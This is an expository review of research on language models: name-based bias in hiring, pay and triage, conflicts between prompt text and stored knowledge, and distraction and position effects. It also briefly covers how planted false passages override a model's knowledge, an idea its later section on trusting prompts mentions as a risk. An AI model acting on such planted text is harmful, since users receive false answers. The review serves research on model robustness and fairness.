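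The vectors at the decision token showed the same interaction. At layer 27, the average distance between the Mallon vector and the near-miss vectors was 1.31 with a positive result, 1.09 with an unknown one and 0.72 with a negative one. The distances among the near-miss vectors did not vary with the result.

The name may also have changed how the model interpreted the question. The researcher asked what "public health actions" would involve in the typhoid scenario. With ordinary names, the model's first suggestion depended on the test result. It suggested investigating the household after a negative result, investigating the cook after an unknown one, and isolating the cook after a positive one. For Mary Mallon, it always suggested isolating the cook first. So when asked whether the evidence justified action, the model may have been considering quarantine for Mallon but only an investigation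 for some other cooks.

This forum post covers one model and one unusually famous name. Early trials with two other small models suggested the same effect, but it was much weaker for John Snow, the doctor who traced a cholera outbreak to a London water pump, and for Mallon herself in a story about a data breach. The experiment shows that a name can interact with evidence, but it doesn't establish that names usually do.

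### Personal names in hiring, education and medicine

Most applicants are not famous, so a model can't recall their life story from a name, but the name can still suggest sex, ethnicity or nationality. In *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026) gave 14 models 24,024 pairs of applicants for real job adverts. The profiles in each pair were identical except for the name, which was common among White Americans in one and among Black Americans in the other. The models answered "yes" or "no" to whether an applicant should get a telephone interview.

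GPT-3.5 Turbo, from 2023, answered "yes" 2.12 percentage points more often for the White names. Among the 13 later models, nine favoured the Black names by between 0.37 and 3.01 points, and four showed no significant difference. The researchers describe this as a reversal between generations of models, though they tested only one model from the older generation. Most of the later models also favoured women, by up to 5.80 points.

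The gap between groups is smaller than the number of decisions that changed:

| Model | White minus Black names, in points | Pairs with different decisions |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | +2.12 | 5.8% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | −3.01 | 15.2% |
| Gemma 4 31B | −0.67 | 2.3% |

Llama 3.1 8B gave different decisions in 3,643 pairs. About 2,180 favoured the Black name and 1,460 the White name. Most of the differences therefore cancelled out in the average, but individual applicants would still have lost interviews because of their names.

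Some of these changes may have little to do with ethnicity. In *Bias in the Tails*, Nghiem, Nguyen-Le and colleagues (2026) had four models summarise each résumé under eight names, then had two models score the candidates. When the scoring models read the résumé itself, two versions of the same candidate fell on opposite sides of a pass mark in 2.9% of comparisons for one model and 5.6% for the other. When they read only the summary's evaluative last sentence, the rates rose to 10.2% and 8.8%, but no group consistently gained or lost.

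Nghiem and colleagues also generated every summary twice with the same name but different random seeds. In 72–88% of the cases where a new name changed the tone of the last sentence a lot, a new seed did too, so name swaps mostly affected cases that were already unstable.

The strongest null result covers hiring, lending and medical triage. Vohra and Ravikiran (2026), in *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, sent 40,726 requests to five recent models, including GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet 5. The models rated applications, made yes-or-no decisions and ranked candidates. None of 36 planned comparisons between ethnic groups was significant after correction for multiple testing. In hiring, Black names were rated 0.047 points higher on a five-point scale but shortlisted 0.2 percentage points less often (confidence interval −0.5 to +0.2).

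The order of the list mattered at least as much as the names. Being listed first raised an application's ranking by 0.094 standard deviations, while the largest effect of a name was 0.049, although the difference was not significant. When four applications were identical except for the names, the models described the request as a fairness or bias test 89% of the time and ranked all four equally. Vohra and Ravikiran therefore took their ranking results from lists that mixed stronger and weaker applications. They used only 12 basic profiles in each field, and their least sensitive comparison could miss effects below 0.22 standard deviations.

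Pay estimates show a more consistent gap. Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues (2026), in *Before a Human Reads the Name*, made male and female versions of 2,484 résumés and had five mostly older models estimate a salary as either an ordinary recruiter or a senior expert. The male versions got a higher average estimate in all ten combinations of model and role, by 0.98% to 2.82%. But the versions also differed in descriptive words, such as "decisive" for men and "empathetic" for women. With those words held fixed, a male name, title and pronouns raised the estimate in three of four models acting as the recruiter and in one of four acting as the expert.

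Evidence from outside the United States is more limited. *Can AI Judge You?* (2026) cites one study in which models shortlisted applicants with dominant-caste Indian names more often. It also cites a study that changed the names in Indian interview transcripts to suggest a different gender, caste or region and found no significant effect.

In *Name of Thrones*, Sakunkoo and Sakunkoo (2025) gave GPT-4o mini only a student's name and asked for predictions. The average predicted mathematics score was 87.8 for Chinese boys' names, 84.7 for White boys' names and 79.2 for Thai boys' names. The model predicted higher scores but suggested lower pay for girls than for boys. These gaps are large because the model had no other information, so they are weak evidence of how it would mark an actual piece of work.

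In medicine, Vohra and Ravikiran's triage results are the clearest test of names themselves. Studies of patients' ethnicity more generally also find small effects or none. *Assessing and mitigating demographic bias in large language models for diagnostic radiology* found no significant differences in GPT-5's accuracy when it worked from text. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was less accurate for Hispanic men than for White men under one kind of prompt (odds ratio 0.91, p = 0.03), but in 108 comparisons, chance alone would produce about five results with p < 0.05.

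The names in these tests may also differ in how they split into tokens. In *Who Gets a Token, and What Does It Carry?*, Nayeem and Rafiei (2026) found that 64.8% of White men's names in their sample of fairly common first names stayed whole in at least one of 12 tokenizers, compared with 12.1% of Black women's. They then compared whole and split names from the same ethnic group and sex, matched for frequency and length. Inside three small models, the split was associated with differences in how strongly words like "excellent" came up in hiring and lending prompts.

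### When a name is evidence

A shift is sometimes appropriate. If an investor asks whether PDVSA is a risky borrower, a model that ignored the company's history would give a worse answer. But that history should make no difference if the investor asks what risk a particular sentence describes. The audit's tasks are of this second kind, but Elbouanani and colleagues acknowledge that their scores may partly reflect knowledge of the world rather than unfairness.

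The name also has to identify the right entity. A real history of carrying typhoid would be a good reason to take a cook's positive test more seriously, though that history would matter less in a cholera outbreak. Llama's way of combining the name with the evidence was therefore partly reasonable. If it made a mistake, it was in treating a suspect in an invented outbreak as a historical woman.

An ordinary first name doesn't identify a particular person. At most, it is evidence about the average of a group, and a résumé already contains better evidence about the applicant. A model that lowers a salary estimate because of such a name is basing the estimate on the group rather than the applicant.

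### Whether masking names helps

If a name shouldn't affect the judgement, it can be replaced with "X". The model then gets the same prompt for every entity, so the name can't cause differences between them. In the audit, this did not significantly change average accuracy, so the models evidently didn't need the names to label the sentences. The average could also hide a gain for the few names that caused many errors, such as North Korea.

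Invented names remove less of a name's influence. In the 2025 test, Elbouanani and colleagues replaced each politician with a fictional person of the same sex, age and country. The labels became more consistent and, in most cases, slightly more accurate. But women's names still got more positive labels than men's, and Russian and other non-Western names got less positive ones.

Names can also reveal information that someone has deliberately removed. In *Obscured but Not Erased*, Pelosio, Batra and colleagues (2025) used questions that invite a stereotype, such as which of two families, one Indian and one Iraqi, has a home that is hard to sell because it smells. The text doesn't include this information, so the right answer is "unknown". When they replaced the nationalities with typical first names, GPT-4o's error rate was still 68% of the original, and GPT-4o mini's was 76%.

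The rest of the text can have the same effect. In the salary experiment, where the name, title and pronouns had a detectable effect, they accounted for between a third and three-fifths of the gap between men and women. Descriptive words accounted for the rest, and masking the name would not remove them. Tests of names that resemble places or minerals showed that automatic masking can also miss unusual names.

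Masking a name is a poor choice when the answer depends on who or what the name refers to, because it removes useful knowledge along with the bias. For decisions about individuals, Nghiem and colleagues suggest running the same application twice under the same name and having a person review it if the two results differ widely. This check needs no information about ethnicity or sex, and in their data it would have flagged roughly three-quarters of the cases in which a different name changed the tone sharply.

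## When the prompt contradicts what the model knows

A name can also lead a model to recall a fact that the prompt contradicts. Researchers often study this with prompts like the following:

> The capital of Poland is London. Q: What is the capital of Poland? A:

A model that relies on the prompt answers "London", while one that relies on its stored knowledge answers "Warsaw". The prompt creates a knowledge conflict, as does a real name beside a false date in MemoReason. This conflict makes a convenient test because the answer shows which source the model used. If the first sentence named Warsaw, both sources would lead to the same answer.

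Models sometimes answer from the prompt and sometimes from what they learned in training. Which one they use depends on the model, how well it learned about the country, the text around the false sentence and, to a surprising degree, the wording of the question.

### Early experiments

Longpre, Perisetla and colleagues (2021), in *Entity-Based Knowledge Conflicts in Question Answering*, created conflicts by swapping names. They took questions that came with a passage containing the answer, and replaced the answer throughout the passage with another name. For a question about whom the United States fought in the First World War, the altered passage said that it had declared war on Taiwan instead of Germany. Counting only questions that the model got right with the original passage, they calculated

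**memorisation ratio = original answers / (original answers + substitute answers)**

Suppose a model answers "Germany" 20 times, "Taiwan" 60 times and something else 20 times. Its ratio is 20/(20 + 60), or 25%. The ratio excludes the other answers, which make up a fifth of the total.

Longpre and colleagues mostly tested versions of Google's T5 that they had trained to answer questions from retrieved passages. On questions from the training data, the ratio rose from under 15% in the smallest model to at least 50% in the largest. Some training passages did not contain the answer, which encouraged the model to ignore the passages. When every training passage contained the answer, the model almost never answered from memory.

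Yu, Merullo and Pavlick (2023), in *Characterizing Mechanisms for Factual Recall in Language Models*, introduced the Poland prompt. They paired 248 countries and territories with each other's capitals to make 62,992 prompts, and tested GPT-2 and Pythia models. Pythia's training text is public, so they could count how often each name appears in it. The more often the country appeared, the more often the model answered with the capital it had memorised.

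Models were also less likely to repeat a frequently mentioned capital, such as Beijing, than a rare one, such as Palikir in Micronesia. Longpre and colleagues had found nearly the opposite when they replaced people's names. On questions close to the training data, their model answered with famous substitutes more often than obscure ones. The difference may arise because a model that has learned a lot about Beijing has also learned that it is the capital of China, which counts against its being the capital of Poland. A famous person's name, by contrast, may just be easier to produce.

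### Thirty-one models and six kinds of fact

In *Memory vs. Context?* (September 2026), Fouilhé, Asher and Muller repeated the experiment on 31 open models from the Pythia, GPT-2, Qwen3 and Ministral-3 families, ranging from 124 million to 32 billion parameters. They used 47,299 prompts about capitals and added five other kinds of fact. The table shows how often the models gave the memorised answer on average, and the rank correlation between that share and model size.

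| Kind of fact | Prompts | Memorised answers | Correlation with size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Country's capital | 47,299 | 30% | 0.48 |
| Athlete's sport | 532 | 22% | 0.80 |
| Book's author | 500 | 18% | 0.81 |
| Company's head office | 500 | 7% | 0.77 |
| Company's founder | 203 | 7% | 0.81 |
| Country's official language | 193 | 58% | 0.43 |

For every kind of fact, larger models more often gave the memorised answer instead of the one in the prompt, partly because they had memorised more facts. Even when the prompt contradicted nothing, GPT-2 and the smaller Pythia models could not say who wrote any of the books in the test, so they had no memorised answer to give. The correlations with size are weakest for capitals and official languages, which most of the models had memorised. Size still matters for those facts, but less than the other rows suggest.

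Later training as an assistant had no consistent effect. On questions about capitals, it made Ministral-3 Instruct models 41 percentage points more likely to give the memorised answer, but made Ministral-3 reasoning models 14 points less likely and Qwen3 models 10 points less likely. Fouilhé and colleagues gave every model plain text without the usual chat markers and allowed only ten tokens for the answer, so the reasoning models had no room to reason. The same models might behave differently in a chat application.

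To test the effect of frequency, the researchers sorted countries into ten groups by how common their names are in general English text. They counted a model as supporting the earlier finding if the correlation between frequency and memorised answers was at least 0.3 and the most common group exceeded the rarest by at least five points. Seventeen of the 31 models met both conditions, and seven others showed a weaker version of the pattern. These six models illustrate the range:

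| Model | Memorised answers, rarest countries | Memorised answers, most common countries |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia-12B | 10.9% | 74.5% |
| Qwen3-Base-4B | 2.0% | 65.9% |
| Ministral-3 Instruct 14B | 62.6% | 93.4% |
| Qwen3-Base-14B | 25.3% | 24.0% |
| Qwen3-32B | 11.4% | 9.3% |
| Qwen3-14B | 2.4% | 0.3% |

Ministral-3 Instruct 14B did not count as support because its correlation was close to zero. Most of its difference came from the rarest group. Qwen3-14B is weak evidence either way because it almost never gave the memorised answer, so frequency could have little effect. Qwen3-32B and Qwen3-Base-14B are better counterexamples because they gave that answer often enough for an effect to show.

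Fouilhé and colleagues suggest that models trained on far more text may know even rarely mentioned countries so well that frequency no longer makes a difference. Qwen3 models were trained on about 36 trillion tokens, while Pythia models were trained on 300 billion. The smaller Qwen3-Base models were trained on the same amount of text as the larger ones but still show a strong effect of frequency, so if this explanation is right, the model must also be large. The researchers also note that word counts from general English may not match those in Qwen3's training data.

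### Supporting passages and unrelated text

The Poland prompt gives no reason to believe its first sentence. Fouilhé and colleagues therefore replaced such sentences with fluent passages of about 120 tokens that elaborated the same false claim. All 31 models became more likely to give the prompt's answer, with a median increase of 19 percentage points. Qwen3-Base-8B went from 39% to 97%, while GPT-2 medium gained only one point because it already followed the prompt 94% of the time.

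Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Adaptive Chameleon or Stubborn Sloth*, found a similar contrast in chat models, including ChatGPT and GPT-4. They created some false passages by swapping a single name, as in a sentence stating that London, the capital of the USA, has the Washington Monument. The models tended to keep their stored answer, perhaps because the monument still pointed to Washington. They kept it less often when the passage was a whole text that ChatGPT had written to support a false answer. One such text claimed that Néma was the capital of the Kingdom of France and cited a government website.

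The models usually answered in line with these texts. When the prompt contained two of them and no passage supporting the stored answer, ChatGPT kept its stored answer only 3.7% of the time and GPT-4 8.9%. With one passage supporting each answer, ChatGPT chose the stored answer 43.0% of the time and GPT-4 65.4%, or about 80% for the most popular entities. The written passages avoided contradictions but also added invented evidence, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of coherence.

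Text unrelated to the claim can also change the answer, but not in a consistent direction. Fouilhé and colleagues put a paragraph about plant cells between the false sentence and the question. In Pythia-2.8B, the share of answers like "London" rose from 29% to 93%. In Qwen3-4B it fell by 28 points, and in the 3B version of Ministral-3 Base by 39. Adding a second copy of the false sentence raised the share to between 85% and 97% in Pythia models of every size.

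Some small models made little use of the sentence's meaning. When prompts included a statement such as "The capital of Poland is *not* London", Pythia-160M still preferred the negated answer (here, "London") in 97% of cases, about as often as without the "not". For Pythia-12B, adding "not" reduced the rate from 51% to 9%.

### The wording of the question

Fouilhé and colleagues also kept the false sentence and changed only what followed it. They compared five endings:

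- "Q: What is the capital of Poland? A:"
- "The capital of Poland is"
- "Poland's capital is"
- "I learned that the capital of Poland is"
- "Of course, the capital of Poland is"

With the first ending, Qwen3-14B preferred the memorised capital in 0.0% of prompts. This rose to 71.0% with "The capital of Poland is" and 95.0% with "Of course". Qwen3-32B went from 2.1% with the question to 95.2% with "Of course". The paper's abstract gives the largest effect of wording as 80 points, but in the full results it is 95. The older GPT-2 models were much less sensitive, with differences of 7 to 16 points.

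Fouilhé and colleagues don't know which features of the language cause these shifts. The "Q:" and "A:" may make the prompt look like a reading exercise, in which the answer should come from the text. "Of course" usually introduces something everybody knows, so a true statement is a more natural continuation.

These results limit what any experiment with a single wording can establish about a model. Depending on how the prompt ends, Qwen3-14B appears either to follow the prompt's correction almost every time or to answer from memory almost every time. The frequency test used only the question form, so frequency might matter in Qwen3-14B with a wording that makes it answer from memory more often.

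### Heads that favour one source

Attention heads can copy "London" from the prompt or fetch "Warsaw" from the vector at "Poland". To find heads that favour one answer, Yu and colleagues measured how much each head directly adds to the logit of "London" compared with the logit of "Warsaw".

In Pythia-1.4B, one attention head in layer 15 strongly favoured memorised capitals. When Yu and colleagues multiplied its value vectors by −0.7, which reversed and slightly weakened its effect, answers from the prompt rose from 26% to 86% and memorised answers fell from 43% to 4%. Strengthening the head had less effect, raising memorised answers only to about 50%, possibly because the feed-forward blocks also have to supply the fact.

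The "memory head" seems to specialise in geography. The words it promotes most are largely geographical, and reversing it did not help with other kinds of fact, such as which company developed the Apple A5 chip. For those facts, the model gave fewer memorised answers, fewer answers from the prompt, and more answers that were neither.

A head's role can also change with the prompt. *Taming Knowledge Conflicts in Language Models* (Li, Chen and Tong, 2025) removed heads one at a time from Google's Gemma 2B and measured the probability of the false capital, first with a single false sentence in the prompt and then with a coherent passage. The table shows the four heads whose removal raised that probability most in the single-sentence prompts.

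| Head removed | Change with one false sentence | Change with a coherent passage |
|---|---|---|
| Layer 8, head 0 | +0.18 | +0.04 |
| Layer 15, head 6 | +0.16 | +0.08 |
| Layer 9, head 3 | +0.13 | −0.17 |
| Layer 13, head 5 | +0.11 | −0.13 |

Removing either of the last two heads made the false answer more likely in one kind of prompt and less likely in the other. The names "memory head" and "context head" therefore describe what a head does in a particular prompt rather than a fixed function.

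The effects of intervening on individual heads also don't add up. When the prompt contained a coherent false passage, the true capital had a probability of 0.03. Intervening on the single most useful head raised this to 0.12, and intervening on the top three raised it to 0.24, but intervening on the top ten raised it to only 0.14. Li and colleagues suggest that changing early heads alters the input to later ones, and therefore what the later heads do.

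Fouilhé and colleagues used a technique called the logit lens to convert the running vector after each layer into scores for the two capitals. In every model family, a clear preference for one capital appeared only in the second half of the layers. This fits the finding that Qwen3-8B copies names from the prompt in its later layers.

### Predicting which source an answer used

When the prompt and the model's memory agree, the answer doesn't show which one the model used. In *Probing for Knowledge Attribution in Large Language Models*, Brink, Boer and Ulmer (2026) trained probes on the model's internal vectors to detect which source it used.

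They avoided conflicts in the training data. If a model knew an entity, they removed its name from a Wikipedia passage so that the model had to recall it. If not, they left the name in so that the model had to read it. On three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, the best probes reached F1 scores of 0.95 to 0.96. Classifiers that saw only the text scored about 0.65 to 0.68, so differences in wording explain some but not most of this result.

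The probes had not been trained on prompts with false statements. On these prompts, a simpler version of the probe scored between 0.77 and 0.81, while an earlier probe trained on conflicts scored between 0.64 and 0.76. When the model knew the answer to a question and the passage also contained it, the probe attributed 87% of the model's answers to the passage. This suggests models usually take the answer from the passage when they can, though nobody can check the probe directly in such cases.

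### The three-regimes account

Longpre and colleagues found models that often ignored the passage, while Xie and colleagues found models that readily believed it. In *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict* (May 2026), Jeripity Venkata argues that such results only seem to disagree because researchers studied three different situations, each with its own deciding factor:

- **The prompt contains only a document and a question.** The quality of the document decides, especially its coherence.
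- **The model has already given its own answer.** How well it knows the fact decides.
- **The prompt states which source to use.** The instruction decides.

Jeripity Venkata tested five chat models on 450 questions, each with a one-sentence false claim. The table shows how often the models accepted the claim. The obscure and famous groups each contain a third of the questions, sorted by Wikipedia page views. The last column comes from a separate test of 100 questions, in which the prompt told the model to use its own knowledge.

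| Model | Claim alone, obscure | Claim alone, famous | After own answer, obscure | After own answer, famous | Told to use own knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 100% | 99% | 95% | 72% | 8% |
| GPT-5.5 | 99% | 99% | 95% | 71% | 6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 97% | 97% | 96% | 95% | 12% |
| DeepSeek V3 | 97% | 94% | 64% | 43% | 71% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 95% | 72% | 85% | 54% | 51% |

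When the prompt told them to use only the document, all five accepted the claim every time. The instruction therefore had a very large effect. Having already answered also made four of the models more resistant, particularly on famous facts. The previous answer had to appear as the model's own turn in the conversation. Merely telling Claude or GPT-5.5 what it had said earlier changed much less. (The paper's discussion gives GPT-5.5's rate for famous facts after its own answer as 94.6%, but that is its rate for obscure ones.)

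The account explains the earlier disagreements less well. Jeripity Venkata did not vary the coherence of the documents, so the evidence for that factor comes from Xie and colleagues and, later, the 31-model replication. Coherence probably explains part of the gap. But Longpre and colleagues' T5 models had also trained on passages that sometimes lacked the answer, and training on better passages nearly removed the problem without any change to the test. Jeripity Venkata also attributes to Longpre and colleagues a figure of 47% stubborn answers across seven models, which does not appear in their paper.

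Another of the disagreements, between Xie and colleagues and a supposed paper by Augenstein and others, is not real. The reference for the supposed paper carries the identifier of Xie and colleagues' own study, which reported both results.

The Poland prompt is a harder test of the account. It contains one false sentence and a question, so familiarity should matter little. Yet common countries led to more memorised answers in 17 of 31 models, and Llama 4 Maverick shows the same pattern in Jeripity Venkata's own data. Rewording the question could also reverse the result, even with the same document. The account could explain this if "Of course" works as a hidden instruction to use general knowledge, but it would then be hard to test, because nobody could assign a prompt to a situation before seeing the answers.

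Explicit instructions also don't fully control whether a model uses the prompt or its own knowledge. In *Task Matters*, Sun, Bai and Dredze (2025) gave six models multiple-choice questions with passages that agreed or disagreed with each model's beliefs. When told to answer from its own knowledge, GPT-5.2 was right 89.2% of the time with an agreeing passage, 33.7% with a plausible contradictory passage, and 71.8% with an implausible one. When told to use only the passage, every model still did worse if the passage contradicted its beliefs, and GPT-5.2's score fell by about 31 points with implausible passages.

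Those figures are far from the perfect compliance in Jeripity Venkata's test, perhaps because Sun and colleagues used longer passages, some of them absurd, such as one in which a dance party caused the grooves on Mars's moon Phobos. Coherence, familiarity and instructions seem to act together in all three situations. Knowing these factors is more useful for choosing what to hold constant when comparing experiments than for predicting which one will decide the outcome.

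### When the prompt should win

"London" is the right answer if the false sentence comes from a story about an imaginary Europe, but it is wrong if the sentence comes from an unreliable web page and the user wants to know the real capital.

When facts have changed since training, a model should usually follow the prompt. Fouilhé and colleagues give the example of the men's football World Cup, which Argentina held from 2022 until Spain won the 2026 final. A model that learned Argentina was the champion needs to accept a prompt that names Spain. A model should also follow a company's documents over its training when answering questions about that company's rules. Brink and colleagues cite Air Canada, which had to compensate a customer after its chatbot described a nonexistent refund rule.

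Accurate text in a prompt helps models answer correctly. In *KScope*, Xiao, Chen and colleagues (2025) asked nine models each question 100 times in varied wording, to separate firm beliefs from guesses. With a passage that supported the right answer, all nine gave consistently correct answers to more questions, in both medicine and general knowledge. Some also guessed more on certain datasets, possibly because the passages were long. The features of a passage that corrected a firm false belief differed from those that helped an uncertain model, so a text that helps when a model is uncertain may not work when it is confidently wrong.

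Following the prompt is dangerous when a search tool retrieves errors or somebody has planted false text for the model to find. Irrelevant text can also cause errors. In Brink and colleagues' tests, relying on an irrelevant passage when the model already knew the answer raised the risk of error by up to about 70%, while relying on memory when the answer was in the passage raised it by about 30%.

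A model that always follows the passage, or always answers from memory, will therefore get some questions wrong. Longpre and colleagues added altered passages to their model's training, which cut its memorisation ratio on training questions from 29.5% to 2.6% and raised its accuracy on unaltered news questions by 4.4 points. But a model that has learned to rely on every passage will also repeat false ones. Sun and colleagues found the same trade-off with prompting methods that increase reliance on the passage. These methods helped when the answer should come from the text and did harm when it should come from memory.

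Developers can mark retrieved text as a document, but they also need to tell the model how far to trust it. Jeripity Venkata's results suggest that this works well for short false claims in some commercial models but only partly in Llama and DeepSeek. If nobody knows which source is right, the most useful answer reports both, for example that the text gives London as Poland's capital but the model's own knowledge is that it is Warsaw. In Sun and colleagues' tests, conflict also lowered models' scores on a task that required this kind of answer.

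## Irrelevant mentions and position in the prompt

Adding an irrelevant paragraph about plant cells to the prompt changed some models' answers about the capital of Poland. Such text can have an effect because its words become more likely to appear in the answer, and because it changes how far the useful words are from the answer.

### Words that have already appeared

Niu, Yuan and colleagues (2025) introduced the term contextual entrainment in *Llama See, Llama Do*. It means that once a token has appeared in the prompt, the model gives it a higher score as a possible answer, whether or not it is relevant. The researchers put a short text before simple factual questions, such as what colour mangoes are on the inside. The text could be related ("On the inside, bananas are white"), irrelevant ("The capital of Canada is Ottawa") or a single random word ("Promotion"). They compared the logits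 of the added word and the correct answer with and without this text.

The added word's logit rose in all five models tested (GPT-2 XL and four Llama models). The table shows the averages for Llama 3.1 8B.

| Text added | Added word, before | Added word, after | Change in correct answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Related | 8.94 | 13.02 | +0.75 |
| Irrelevant | 3.05 | 7.96 | −1.23 |
| Random word | 3.19 | 7.19 | −1.17 |

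The log odds of a random word over the correct answer rose by 5.2, because the random word gained about 4.0 and the correct answer lost about 1.2. This multiplied the random word's odds relative to the correct answer by more than 170. But its average probability rose only from 0.03% to 0.35% because it started so low, so a user would almost never see a random word such as "Promotion" as the answer. Entrainment is more of a risk when the added word was already a plausible answer.

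Related text often helped. Given "In Argentina, people speak the language of", Llama's top continuations included "love" and "football". When a sentence about Russians speaking Russian came before the prompt, they included "Spanish".

False statements had a larger effect than true ones. "Japan is in Africa" raised the score of "Africa" as Greece's continent more than "Japan is in Asia" raised the score of "Asia". The false sentence is about Japan and the question is about Greece, so this isn't a knowledge conflict like the Poland prompt. Niu and colleagues conclude that the effect is mechanical, because it occurs even with random words, but that meaning changes its strength.

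### Switching off the heads

To find the attention heads responsible, Niu and colleagues gave each of the 1,024 heads in Llama 3.1 8B a switch that could set its output to zero. Gradient descent can't directly train a switch that is either on or off, so they used a smooth approximation. The training favoured settings that raised the correct answer above the distracting word while switching off few heads. They trained a separate set of switches for each kind of fact and tested each set on facts held back from training.

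For capital cities, the search selected 36 heads, or 3.5% of the total. A distracting sentence normally raised the logit of the wrong capital by 4.24, but by only 0.14 with the 36 heads switched off. In one example, the prompt stated that the capital of Germany is Moscow and then asked for the capital of Nigeria. Berlin and Moscow were the second and fourth most likely next tokens, and switching off the heads moved them to 53rd and 68th. With the heads off, the model's accuracy in arithmetic, spelling correction and translation fell by at most 3 percentage points.

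The set of heads varies with the kind of fact and from one search to the next. Other kinds of fact needed different sets, of 30 to 110 heads. When the researchers repeated the search for capitals five times, it selected 60 to 96 heads, and two runs shared only 32% to 55% of the heads that either selected. This overlap is far greater than chance would produce, but low enough to suggest that several groups of heads can do the same job.

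In *Sentence-Level Contextual Entrainment in Large Language Models*, Liu and Chu (2026) looked for attention heads that matter across many kinds of fact. They measured how much including a sentence in the prompt raised the average log probability of that sentence's tokens as an answer. Across six models, switching off a shared 2–4% of heads reduced this rise from 2.02 to 1.11, while switching off the same number of randomly chosen heads left it at 2.01.

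Switching off the shared heads didn't always restore accuracy. In the chat version of Llama 3.1 8B, a true but irrelevant fact lowered accuracy from 82.8% to 77.7%, and switching off the heads brought it back to 82.2%. In the base version of Gemma 2 9B, which has no chat training, accuracy fell from 61.5% to 7.8% and recovered only to 9.3%, so entrainment can't fully explain that fall. A base model may, for example, continue the text in some other way instead of answering.

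### Larger models

Kukreja, Sah and colleagues (2026), in *Better and Worse with Scale*, measured entrainment in seven Cerebras-GPT models. Between the smallest model (111 million parameters) and the largest (13 billion), the boost to a false answer fell from 9.69 to 2.30, while the boost to a random word rose from 0.82 to 1.97. Pythia models showed the same two trends. The false statements contradicted the fact being tested, as in "The capital of Germany is Munich", so the fall fits the earlier finding that larger models more often give the memorised answer. Stored knowledge can't counteract a random word in the same way, because the word doesn't contradict any fact.

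Liu and Chu found a different trend for false statements. In larger models, the boost to a whole false sentence was slightly greater, while the boost to true sentences and opinions was smaller. The two measures aren't equivalent. A larger model may give a false sentence a lower initial probability, which leaves more room for an increase when the sentence appears in the prompt.

Chat training reduced the loss of accuracy but didn't eliminate it. In Liu and Chu's main test, a false statement about the subject of the question cut base Llama 3.1 8B's accuracy from 79.4% to 22.4%, and the chat version's from 79.2% to 55.3%.

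### Irrelevant sentences in word problems

In an early study of distraction in mathematics, Shi and colleagues (2023) found that models could reliably solve school problems and then fail when someone added an irrelevant sentence. In 2024, Mirzadeh and colleagues included a similar test, GSM-NoOp, in their work on GSM-Symbolic. They added remarks that sound relevant but don't affect the answer, such as that some of the kiwis in a problem were smaller than average. Accuracy fell by up to 65%, often because models subtracted the smaller kiwis.

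Reasoning models still have this weakness. In *Lost in the Noise*, Lee, Jo and colleagues (2026) gave seven reasoning models from 2025 tasks with useless text added. The text was a random document, an unrelated chat, or a passage that another model had written to resemble the question. The table shows the models' percentage accuracy on problems from AIME 2025, a difficult American school competition.

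| Model | Nothing added | Random document | Unrelated chat | Similar passage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS 120B | 93.0 | 86.7 | 85.4 | 90.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 87.7 | 81.3 | 83.3 | 83.2 |
| Qwen3 4B Thinking | 82.7 | 60.0 | 60.0 | 59.3 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 76.0 | 69.8 | 69.3 | 41.4 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 73.3 | 63.2 | 66.7 | 70.0 |
| Qwen3 30B Thinking | 56.0 | 46.2 | 47.3 | 45.2 |
| DeepSeek-R1 Distill 8B | 41.0 | 31.1 | 30.8 | 26.7 |

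Every model did worse with every kind of added text. A random document can't mislead a model about a mathematics problem the way a remark about small kiwis can, but adding one lowered even the two strongest models' scores by more than six points.

The paper's headline figure, a drop of up to 80%, is less informative because it comes from the weakest model and is based on a harmonic mean over 11 tasks, which very low scores affect strongly. That model's score on one task fell from 10.2 to 0.8. With an ordinary average, its overall drop is about 45%.

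The more closely the added text resembled the question, the more the models wrote before answering, but the extra reasoning didn't stop their accuracy from falling. *Are Reasoning Vision-Language Models Robust to Semantic Visual Distractions?* (2026) reports a similar result for images. Reasoning models mentioned irrelevant details more often than the models they were built from, and much more often in wrong answers than in right ones.

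Lee and colleagues also found that Qwen3 4B gave more attention to irrelevant text when its answer was wrong. The attention may not have caused the errors, since a model that is already making a mistake may return to the irrelevant text more often. Training results suggest that the problem is partly fixable. When the researchers rewarded a Qwen3 4B model both for right answers and for picking out the useful information, its average score with similar passages rose from 24.6 to 33.4. Rewarding right answers alone raised it to 31.5.

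### Lost in the middle

In 2023, Nelson Liu and colleagues reported that models given long prompts used information best when it was at the beginning or end and worst when it was in the middle. The effect became known as "lost in the middle", but some later tests with much longer prompts didn't find it.

Veseli, Chibane and colleagues (2025), in *Positional Biases Shift as Inputs Approach Context Window Limits*, offer an explanation for the disagreement. They measured a prompt's length as a share of the model's context window, the most text it can take in at once. They put a few relevant sentences at the start, middle or end of unrelated text and tested six open models with windows of 8,000 to 128,000 tokens. Their measure of the effect is

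**(accuracy at start − accuracy in middle) + (accuracy at end − accuracy in middle)**

It counts as zero unless both differences are positive. With invented accuracies of 90%, 70% and 85%, it would be 20 + 15, or 35 points.

The effect was strongest when the prompt filled up to half of the context window. In longer prompts, information at the start lost its advantage but information at the end kept it, so accuracy depended mainly on how close it was to the end. The 2023 study used prompts of up to about 6,000 tokens, while one study that found no effect used about 100,000.

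Veseli and colleagues also paired each reasoning question with one that asked only for a fact stated in the prompt. A prompt might state that Julie is younger than Julian and Samantha is younger than Julie, then ask whether Samantha is younger than Julian. The paired question asks whether Julie is younger than Julian. When a model got the paired question right, position made little difference to its reasoning, so the main difficulty was finding the information rather than reasoning from it.

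Newer models have partly overcome the problem. *Positional Failures in Long-Context LLMs* (Zhang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) placed a school mathematics problem in the middle or at the end of a long prompt of other problems. The table shows four models from 2026, with 50 questions per condition. The middle columns give the change in percentage points when the problem moved from the end to the middle.

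| Model | Solved problems, 64,000 tokens | Unsolved problems, 8,000 tokens | Accuracy with a second copy at the end, 8,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.1 | +2 | −36 | 96% |
| Kimi-K2.6 | +2 | −20 | 98% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | −4 | −32 | 96% |
| MiMo-V2.5-Pro | −32 | −56 | 100% |

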